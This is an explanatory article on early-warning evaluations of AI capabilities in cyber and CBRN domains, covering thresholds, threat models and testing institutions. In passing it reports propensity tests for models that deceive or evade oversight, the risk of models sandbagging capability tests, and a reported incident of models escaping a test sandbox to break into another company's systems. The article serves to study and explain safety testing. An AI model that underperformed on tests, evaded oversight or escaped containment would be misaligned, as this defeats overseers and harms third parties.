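# Early-warning evaluations for AI capabilities that threaten national security

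## What an early-warning evaluation is

An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to detect when an artificial intelligence (AI) model is nearing a dangerous capability, before the model reaches it. The main national security concerns are that a model could give serious help with a cyberattack or with making a biological or chemical weapon. Companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, run these tests during development and before release. Government institutes in Britain and the United States run their own.

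Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote the term early-warning evaluation into its safety policy in 2024. The glossary of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines it as an evaluation that measures a model's dangerous capabilities, targets threats the company has already identified, and establishes how close the model is to a level the company has named in advance. A score is therefore a warning only if someone has already decided how much ability would be too much and written a threat model. A threat model is a specific account of who could cause what harm, by what path, and where AI would help.

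Developers express that decision as a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. They publish their thresholds in policies called safety frameworks, and the terms vary by company. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets alert thresholds slightly below them for earlier warning. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the grades High and Critical, while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ties its thresholds to numbered AI Safety Levels. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a model at the High grade in biology as one that could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats.

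Most of these thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. A chatbot may produce alarming text and still give no uplift if any search engine would turn up the same information. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so the existence of a rival's equally capable chatbot does not reduce the measured uplift. Google considers rivals' models later, when it decides whether its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough. It reasons that releasing its own model adds less danger if a comparable model with weaker protections is already public.

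Most of the abilities that worry testers are ones that customers want. Reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments all help to develop drugs, as OpenAI points out, but they could also help someone make a weapon. These are usually called dual-use capabilities. Finding software flaws is another, since defenders need to find flaws to repair them. A company can't remove such abilities without ruining the product, so a worrying test result usually leads to restrictions on use and tighter security rather than to the capability being removed.

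The public learns the results mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's newest models, has separate chapters on capability, safeguards and the model's own conduct. Readers need to know which chapter a test result belongs to in order to understand what it means.

### How it differs from other tests

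General benchmarks are standard sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science that measure how capable a model is overall. Google uses them as a quick first check. When post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) produces a new version of a model, staff use its size, origin and benchmark scores to judge whether it has changed enough to need a full assessment. Early-warning evaluations are part of the full assessment and test for particular threats.

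A test of any format can become an early-warning evaluation when someone ties it to a threat and says what score would be cause for concern. In early 2024 OpenAI contrasted its own experiment, which used human participants, with "automated benchmarking", which uses fixed questions and answers. But Google counts automated benchmarks among its early-warning evaluations, and Anthropic has used Cybench, a public benchmark of cybersecurity puzzles, for the same purpose (*Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, 2025).

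An early-warning evaluation measures how much dangerous help a model could give. It is easily confused with a test of safeguards, which measures whether the model's refusal training, and the filters and monitoring around it, stop people from getting that help. If a model refused half the questions in an early-warning evaluation, its score would reflect both its ability and its refusals. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a research version that the developer has trained not to refuse. OpenAI gave one to the biology experts in its 2024 experiment, and the specialists Anthropic hired in 2023 worked without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered its public products. Developers also need to know what a model can do without safeguards because anyone who steals its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be able to remove those safeguards.

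News coverage tends to conflate findings about safeguards with findings about uplift. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and got AI systems to share instructions for making chemical and biological weapons. These results concern safeguards. Measuring uplift takes a different experiment, which tests whether the instructions would help anyone more than a library would.

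Other tests examine a model's intentions, which researchers more often call propensities. They check whether it cheats, deceives its users or works around human oversight when nobody has asked it to. The Argon report includes an alignment assessment of this kind, which covers cheating and overreach among other things. In a misuse scenario, a person has the bad intention, and a well-behaved model can still be dangerous if it is capable and someone persuades it to help. Google's framework reflects this. The company weighs propensities when it considers misalignment and automated AI research, but its criteria for weapons and cyberattacks concern the safeguards, the scale of the release and the record of attempted misuse. Propensities can still affect capability tests, because a model that recognised a test and did badly on purpose would make its capability score unreliable. Google's chapter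 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks includes a section on this possibility.

### Why developers want notice

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), Google DeepMind's first statement of the policy, says the company would run its evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. A test that detected a threshold only after a model had crossed it would still be worth having, but it would leave the developer with a finished product, a release date and no defences.

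An early warning gives a developer time to prepare and test safeguards before launching a model that needs them. The clearest example is OpenAI's account from June 2025, when the company expected its next models to reach its High threshold in biology. It was training models to withhold laboratory detail from the general public and tightening security around model weights. It used monitors across its products to block suspicious requests, backed by human reviewers. It was also pairing biologists with people skilled at breaking AI safeguards, because few people have both kinds of expertise. OpenAI had already applied early versions of these measures to models below the threshold, such as o3, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review.

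Building relations with governments takes time too. By then OpenAI was working with the British and American testing institutes and with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it had invited government researchers to a biodefence summit the following month. Vetting staff, agreeing on how to handle sensitive material and hardening servers take months, so it makes little sense for a company to wait for a bad result before starting. OpenAI said it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack occurred before deciding how much protection was enough.

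Anthropic also makes a commercial argument that this work "helps us move faster, not slower", because a company that has set its thresholds and plans in advance can keep developing with some confidence. Anthropic has an interest in believing this, but the argument is plausible, since the alternative is to stop and argue about what a result means after it arrives. In the same account, Anthropic judged that its models were getting closer to the threshold for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, and it was spending more to have the security measures ready in time.

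An early-warning evaluation may give only short notice. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was Critical.

### Where the idea came from

Early-warning evaluations began as red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) in July 2023, days after AI companies had made voluntary commitments at the White House to test for biological and cyber risks. Over six months, the company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed its model for harmful information. The experts began with threat models, asking what information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine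 it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be, since causing harm usually takes many correct pieces of information.

They found that the model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas, and that larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the effect on a would-be attacker was probably small at the time but growing fairly fast. It thought that, without safeguards, the risk could become real in two or three years rather than five or more. It called this interval a "window to evaluate nascent risks", an early form of the idea behind early-warning evaluations. The company also wanted to turn what the experts knew into automated tests that it could repeat on each new model. Its forecast of capability has held up well. By June 2025, just under two years later, OpenAI expected its next models to reach High capability in biology.

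OpenAI introduced the language of early warning in January 2024 with *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) OpenAI described its test as a possible "tripwire", a signal that the company should take care and test further. The test compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet, and found at most a mild uplift, too small to be statistically significant. Making that comparison was a more lasting contribution than the result. Earlier red teaming had shown that models could be made to talk about biological threats, but OpenAI observed that it had not shown whether they gave anyone better access to the information than they already had.

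In May 2024 Google DeepMind turned the idea into a standing commitment. Dragan and colleagues set out four steps: identify the paths to severe harm, define the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in them, test models periodically to see whether they are approaching it, and apply a plan when a model triggers a warning. They thought the models of the day did not yet pose these risks. Their colleagues had also been studying how to estimate how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, which a pass-or-fail result can't show, and had collected predictions from expert forecasters. This work provides warning in the strict sense.

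### Which risks count as near-term

Cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons are at the top of nearly every list of AI threats to national security. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce told the US government's AI testing centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are on the list for somewhat different reasons. A cyberattack happens on computers, so an AI model can carry out the steps itself, and cyber is the area in which OpenAI first declared a model Critical. The early concern with biology was access to knowledge, which OpenAI prioritised in 2024 because language models are best at drawing together existing information. Anthropic and OpenAI both stress that equipment, materials and practical skill remain barriers to making a weapon. However, Google notes that defences against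 certain CBRN threats are difficult to build, whereas automated defence may offset some of the advantage that AI gives hackers. Cyber risk is therefore more immediate, but a biological attack would be harder to contain.

Nuclear and radiological weapons come next. The main US effort is a partnership between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff test Claude in a classified setting. In November 2024 the US government also set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, published by the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the taskforce's subjects as including critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, alongside the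 nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber domains. Intelligence work, such as gathering secret information or making sense of it, is a borderline case. Neither the taskforce's published list, which is open-ended, nor Google's framework mentions it.

Company frameworks also cover other dangers, including large-scale manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. These relate to national security, but the idea of early warning developed around weapons and cyberattacks, where governments already had experts who knew what an attacker would need.

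### Who runs the tests

Specialist teams at AI developers do most of the testing. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies what frontier models mean for national security and publishes on cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Team that worked on its 2024 framework. OpenAI long had a Preparedness team, which its older reports mention. The company dissolved the team in August 2026 and divided its work on cyber risk, biological risk and loss of control among other units, according to an article in the Russian technology press, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

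The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is the largest of the government bodies. It has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Star put its staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, with recruits from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues for having such a body because developers follow no common standard when they test their own models, and because "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", which require very sensitive knowledge. Taken literally, the claim about governments is too strong, since companies had been testing for biological risk with hired experts since at least 2023. It is close to true for nuclear weapons, as Anthropic's reliance on a government agency suggests.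 The secrecy limits what outsiders can learn, since the institute does not publish all of its methods.

Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published tests. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations, and coordinates with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies.

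The centre's resources are modest for that job. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story that ran as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently begun informally overseeing the centre's staff, which critics fear could bias its findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

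## How a threat model becomes a test

Companies and governments have published several accounts of how to turn a threat model into a test. The accounts differ in detail, but together they describe five steps. Testers name an attacker and the attacker's resources. They trace the path to the harm and look for the step that holds the attacker back. They then state the least capability a model would need to remove that obstacle, and design a task as a proxy for that capability.

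### Choosing which threats to model

A developer first has to decide which risks deserve this much work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely, which means testing for it with each release that the policy covers:

- It is plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- It is measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
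- It is severe. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- It is net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those actors, using tools like those of 2021.
- People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right afterwards.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It put nuclear and radiological weapons in a lower tier, for risks that need more research. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) criticized OpenAI for not explaining which conditions the excluded risks fail to meet.

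Measurability is the oddest item on the list, since a risk is no smaller because nobody knows how to test for it. Requiring it makes sense for a testing programme, but it favours threats that are easy to test. Nuclear weapons may be an example. OpenAI's plan for nuclear risks mentions the difficulty of handling classified information, which would also make a test hard to build.

Stelling and colleagues report that Cohere, a Canadian developer, declined to assess weapons risks at all, on the grounds that research on them lacked clear threat models and mature methods. It chose to concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". OpenAI keeps working on immature threat models, which seems the better policy when the possible harm is very large.

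### The attacker, the path and the obstacle

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) contains the most systematic public instructions for writing a threat model. The institute, since renamed, is the US government's AI testing centre, and its guidance is voluntary. This second draft was open for public comment until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute wants developers to write their threat models before they train a model, using evidence from similar models already in use to forecast the new model's abilities. Each threat model should identify who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's abilities bear on each task, and what the harm would be.

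The choice of attacker affects every later step. The institute gives the example of a model that finds software flaws automatically. A criminal gang and a national government would use it differently, so it needs two threat models. A threat model should also specify the attacker's resources. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, assumed an attacker who had funding and up to a year but started with no specialised expertise.

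*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains the same idea using ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The ladder is the actor's resources, such as money, expertise, materials, staff and access. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI may add some of the missing ones. The remaining gap is the actor's "distance to harm". A model that explains uranium enrichment barely shortens that distance for someone with no centrifuges, but the same explanation might help a state that already has a nuclear industry a great deal.

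The picture wrongly makes all rungs look alike. In the institute's chain of tasks, any one task that the attacker can't do stops the attack, so help with the task that defeats most people could matter much more than help with an easy one. CSIS makes this point by defining a dangerous capability as one that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". It wants evaluators to name the constraint, then report how much speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise the attacker gains and which human and physical constraints remain.

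Few companies publish threat models in this form. Meta does, and Stelling and colleagues reproduce one of its examples, in which the harm is the automated compromise of a large company's well-protected network. In the scenario, software carries out the whole operation, from breaking in to stealing valuable data or holding the company to ransom, and does it quickly or for much less than such services cost on the black market. Meta then names an ability that would make this possible and that is already close to a test: completing complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional.

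### From the obstacle to a task

Once testers know the obstacle, they must define how capable a model would have to be to remove it. Google sets its Critical Capability Levels by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defining the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause harm through those paths.

Because the level describes a minimal ability, one that every path to the harm requires, a model below it can't contribute much to that harm, whatever else it can do. Google relies on this reasoning when it treats a model below all its levels as an acceptable risk to develop and release. Reaching a level is a reason to add safeguards, but the model may still lead to no harm, because an attacker must also supply everything else on the path.

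The argument also depends on the list of paths being complete. Google considers the foreseeable ones, and an attacker might find an unforeseen path that requires less capability from the model.

Testers can't measure a dangerous capability directly by having a model help build a weapon or attack a real hospital, so they need a safe task that requires the same ability. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to design such tasks with experts in the field and keep them out of the model's training data. It also asks developers to write down how the task, the ability and the threat are connected, and what is uncertain about that connection. Developers can begin with cheap automated tests meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, they should move on to slower, more precise tests.

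This order of testing makes sense only if the cheap task is easier than the real one. A model that fails an easier task would presumably fail the real one too, but failure at a harder task shows very little. The institute's rule for tests of safeguards is that a stand-in be "at least as easy to achieve" as the real outcome, and the same logic applies to tests of capability.

### A worked example: cyberattacks

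*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) shows the whole process from real attacks to a score. Some stages of a cyberattack have traditionally taken experts months, which has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. The researchers argue that the main danger of frontier AI is that it could make those stages cheap. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

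To choose which attack patterns to study, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group across more than 20 countries. They also used detailed records of past breaches from Mandiant, Google's security firm, and a public database of major incidents. They selected attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI, which left seven patterns. These included phishing, malicious software, flooding a service with traffic until it fails, and attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They then divided attacks into the seven stages of a model that the defence company Lockheed Martin had developed for defenders.

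The researchers next drew up a list of the costly stages of an attack from Mandiant's records and checked it with a survey. They chose thirteen high-impact attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 Equifax breach, and recruited ten Google specialists in offensive security. Each specialist took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much in direct expenses a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat each stage. Where two specialists had covered the same attack, they read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. Where only one had, a second specialist gave anonymous feedback. The researchers priced labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

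| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation | Prepares the malicious code or other tools | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to gain entry | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
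| Command and control | Directs the planted software from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 18% |

Preparing the tools and studying the target stand out, but the figures are rough, and some depend heavily on a single case. The average cost of the final stage was $525,000 with the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign in the sample and $16,500 without it.

The survey shows where a skilled professional would spend time and money, but a beginner might get stuck at a different stage. Exploitation took only a tenth of the expert's resources on average, yet a beginner might not be able to do it at all. The table is therefore less useful for judging how AI could create new attackers than for judging how it could help capable groups attack more often, and a threat model about novices would need a separate survey.

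The test used 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside company that had kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers in training. They were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. Some required the model to find and use a flaw in a single service or machine. Others tested whether it could avoid detection or move through a simulated network. For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the system and a set of tools, and it could issue up to 30 commands.

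Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. It often got the details of a command wrong, relied on generic strategies or repeatedly tried small variations. The researchers judged that the model could not give attackers any breakthrough ability, and that the AI of the time mainly helped them work faster and on a larger scale.

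That score is now out of date, since OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity about eighteen months later. The results by type of skill are still useful for designing tests. Gemini succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and 30% at developing malicious software, but only 6% at exploiting flaws. Most public cyber tests concentrated on exploitation, so they would have measured the model where it was weakest and missed where it could help an attacker most. The authors also name reconnaissance as a neglected area in which AI shows significant potential. Their own test gives this little support, since Gemini succeeded at it only 11% of the time, though records of real misuse include many attempts to research targets.

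The example also falls short of the paper's goal, which was to measure how much a model lowers the cost of an attack. The plan was to record the time the model saves, how reliably it works, how much expertise it replaces and how many targets it can handle, then combine these into a single cost score. The paper instead reports the share of challenges Gemini solved, with a chart of the stages where costs might fall. It does not show how to convert a 40% success rate at avoiding detection into money saved, so relating the test results to the threat still requires judgement.

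### What the stand-in leaves out

Physical work is the largest omission from a test run on a computer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that serious harm often requires equipment, a means of distribution and complicated activity in the physical world, and that controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything a model can do. Such a test also misses tacit skill, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. A model can give a correct answer that a beginner still can't carry out at the bench. CSIS cites trials in which AI helped people without expertise write better laboratory plans but made no significant difference to whether participants completed the practical work.

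The challenges also leave out expenses, though less obviously. Google's specialists included expenses when they estimated the cost of the historical attacks, but the challenges supplied the target and the tools, so the model had nothing to buy or build. A real attacker has to pay for infrastructure and find people to do whatever the model can't.

A test of ability also cannot show whether anyone wants to use that ability. The institute covers intent in a separate risk assessment, which estimates how many people might attempt the harm, what motivates them and what other tools they already have. In cybersecurity there is at least some evidence of intent, because Google's 12,000 cases are all things that someone tried to do.

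Most of these omissions make a high score look more alarming than it should, because a real attacker would still face the obstacles that the test left out. The institute warns that a benchmark that is cheap to run may suggest a danger that more realistic testing does not confirm. But some omissions make a score look less alarming than it should, since a determined attacker may have more time or rarer expertise than the testers did. The gap between the test and a real attack is smaller for cyberattacks than for weapons, because real cyberattacks also take place on computers. Even so, a typical challenge has one target and a known solution, while a company's network has thousands of machines and people watching them.

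More realism would help, but the institute notes that imitating an attacker closely can itself be dangerous or unethical, for instance if it means trying to make a volatile substance. After recent containment failures, CSIS thinks testers should not even attempt a perfect copy of the most sensitive settings, and should instead state the limits of each result. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

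### Who checks the threat model

Mistakes in the threat model carry through to every later step. If it specifies the wrong attacker or omits a path to harm, no test will cover the gap, and a low score will be falsely reassuring. Outsiders can compare a cyber threat model with thousands of recorded incidents. Biological threat models have far fewer incidents to compare with, and OpenAI accepts that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. These models therefore depend more on judgement, so it matters who makes those judgements.

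At present, companies mostly set their own threat models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, "reviews and approves" the company's threat models. Developers have a reason to avoid strict threat models, because an AI model that reaches the threshold needs expensive safeguards and may be released late. This could bias many small decisions, such as how skilled to assume the attacker is, even if everyone acts in good faith.

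Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Under one criterion, a company should have its final threat models reviewed by independent experts who are accountable for their opinions or, failing that, explain why it relies on its own staff. On this criterion, Anthropic, xAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon scored 25%, and Microsoft scored 10%. Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 0%.

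Some of the better marks look generous. Anthropic got its 50% for saying that it expected outside auditors to validate the threat modelling in its security programme, which is different from validating its threat models for weapons. The authors disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They also found that only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal paths, so in most cases outsiders can't check the reasoning even informally.

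Companies do consult experts. OpenAI takes advice from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government. Anthropic says its 2025 policy drew on commissioned research, specialists in each field and expert forecasters. Google brings in outside experts "as needed" to assess how close a model is to a threshold. This advice is valuable, as Anthropic's early work with biosecurity experts showed, but it is weaker than validation because the company picks the advisers, decides which of their points to accept, and need not tell anyone whether the advisers agreed with the result.

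Secrecy is a more serious defence, because a full account of what stops people from making a biological weapon, and of what help would get them past it, would be useful to someone trying to make one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that developers may need to share some details only with national security authorities. Anthropic's policy kept some supporting lists confidential but planned to share them with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold dangerous details, and SaferAI's criteria allow companies to black them out. But it is a weak reason to go without independent review, because a reviewer with the right clearance could study the full document in private and publish only a verdict.

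The scores are limited because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers. They acknowledge that a company may do more than its policy promises. Google DeepMind, for example, scored zero for outside validation in the same year that its researchers published a cyber threat analysis detailed enough for anyone to criticise, although all ten specialists they surveyed worked for Google. The frameworks have also changed since they were scored. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored, and in April Google issued a new version of its framework, which still lets the company decide when to involve outside experts.

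## Where the warning level is set

A developer with a sound threat model and a suitable test still has to decide what result would make it act. Companies usually describe a capability threshold in words, then decide what evidence would show that a model has reached it or soon will. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a group that evaluates AI models, found that most of the policies describe dangerous capability levels to compare with test results.

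### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. It still used them to assess its Astra model in September 2026, although by then it was rewriting the framework that contains them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Google's thresholds come from version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026. That is the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its fifth edition of the year.

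OpenAI rates a model High if it would significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and requires safeguards before releasing it. It rates a model Critical if it would open a new route with "no ready precedent", and requires safeguards even during development. Google has Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Anthropic has one threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for new kinds.

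| Threshold | What the model could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Give novices with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, when connected to equipment, produce a biological threat with no human involved | No baseline stated |
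| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws | No baseline stated |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from "only a high level desired goal" | No baseline stated |
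| Google Tracked, CBRN | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm" | A world without generative AI |
| Google Critical, CBRN | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Google Critical, cyber | Give "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |
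| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with potentially catastrophic damage | No baseline stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace the "scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons, so that a well-resourced team could manage without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |

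OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's non-novel threshold describe nearly the same person, a beginner with some technical training who wants to make a known kind of weapon. Google defines its attacker by resources rather than knowledge. A biologist with a doctorate and little money would fall within Google's threshold but would hardly count as a novice under OpenAI's. This difference affects which test to use, because a model that explains textbook material well may help the novice a lot without helping the biologist.

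For their higher thresholds, OpenAI and Anthropic both look for help with weapons that do not yet exist. Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, and asks whether the model could do the work of a specialist so rare that there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The weapon would have to be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

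The baselines also differ, but each is fixed, which matters more than the choice of year. A developer that compared each model only with the one before it could find a small improvement every time and never notice how large the total improvement had become.

There is less agreement about cyberattacks. OpenAI has two levels for them and Google has one. Anthropic's table has rows for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. OpenAI's wording is easier to test than Google's. Evaluators can give a model a well-protected system and see whether it finds a flaw unaided. To apply Google's wording, they have to estimate whether uplift is "sufficient" to add severe harm.

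OpenAI's threshold can be testable and still be in the wrong place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, raises moderate concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. A cyber threshold set too high would also delay OpenAI's safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own, because the High grade in cyber is the only one that automatically requires those safeguards for large-scale use inside the company.

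Google's Tracked level covers harms that fall below its Critical level. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed its definitions of Critical levels to the threats that "warrant the most rigorous governance", which left smaller harms without a level. Since April 2026, a model that reaches a Tracked level has needed safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, in proportion to the harm. A model that reaches a Critical level also needs a safety case, a written argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google has a Tracked level for CBRN but none for cyberattacks, though it may add others as its threat models develop.

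A year earlier, OpenAI had done the opposite, dropping its Low and Medium grades because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. A lower grade has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In biology, Tier 1 covers models that offer little beyond public information or give minor help to experts. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical.

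### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than its Critical levels to leave time for preparing safeguards. The alert is meant only to flag that a model may reach a Critical level before Google's next full assessment. It can draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results, so it need not be a single score.

The right alert threshold depends on how fast models are improving and how long Google will wait before evaluating them again. The safety buffer, which is the margin between the alert threshold and the Critical level, has to be larger than the progress models will make in that time. If the buffer is too small, Google can run its early-warning evaluations more often or lower the alert threshold.

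When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the Critical level and draws up a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. If the model is far from the Critical level and the risk is still acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable, since a test can be easier than its designers thought. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google changed a threshold for that reason or because the alert was inconvenient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review that welcomes the Tracked levels, objects that Google still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability".

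OpenAI's framework has no separate alert threshold, but two of the company's rules serve a similar purpose. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. It has also treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI announced a firm conclusion 25 days later.

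Acting on doubt makes the response come earlier, much as a safety buffer does. But someone chooses the size of a buffer beforehand, whereas how much doubt is needed to trigger OpenAI's rule is a matter of opinion each time.

### What a yearly test would have missed

Scores that Anthropic published in 2025 give some idea of how wide a buffer would have to be. Over a year, its models went from solving about 5% of Cybench, the public set of hacking puzzles, to about a third. They also went from solving under a quarter of a set of high-school-level challenges to nearly all of them.

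Suppose a company had tested only at the beginning and end of that year. On Cybench, it would first have seen a model that solved about one puzzle in twenty, which would not have caused concern. Its next result would have been about six times as high, with no scores in between to show the rise. If progress had been steady, the score would have risen by a little over two percentage points a month, so a ten-point buffer would have lasted just over four months. On the high-school-level set, the same buffer would have lasted less than two months.

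Progress comes in jumps as new models arrive. A single release could account for most of a year's gain. Even a quarterly test might then give no warning, and the developer would have to test each new model. Ratings can rise as quickly as scores. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

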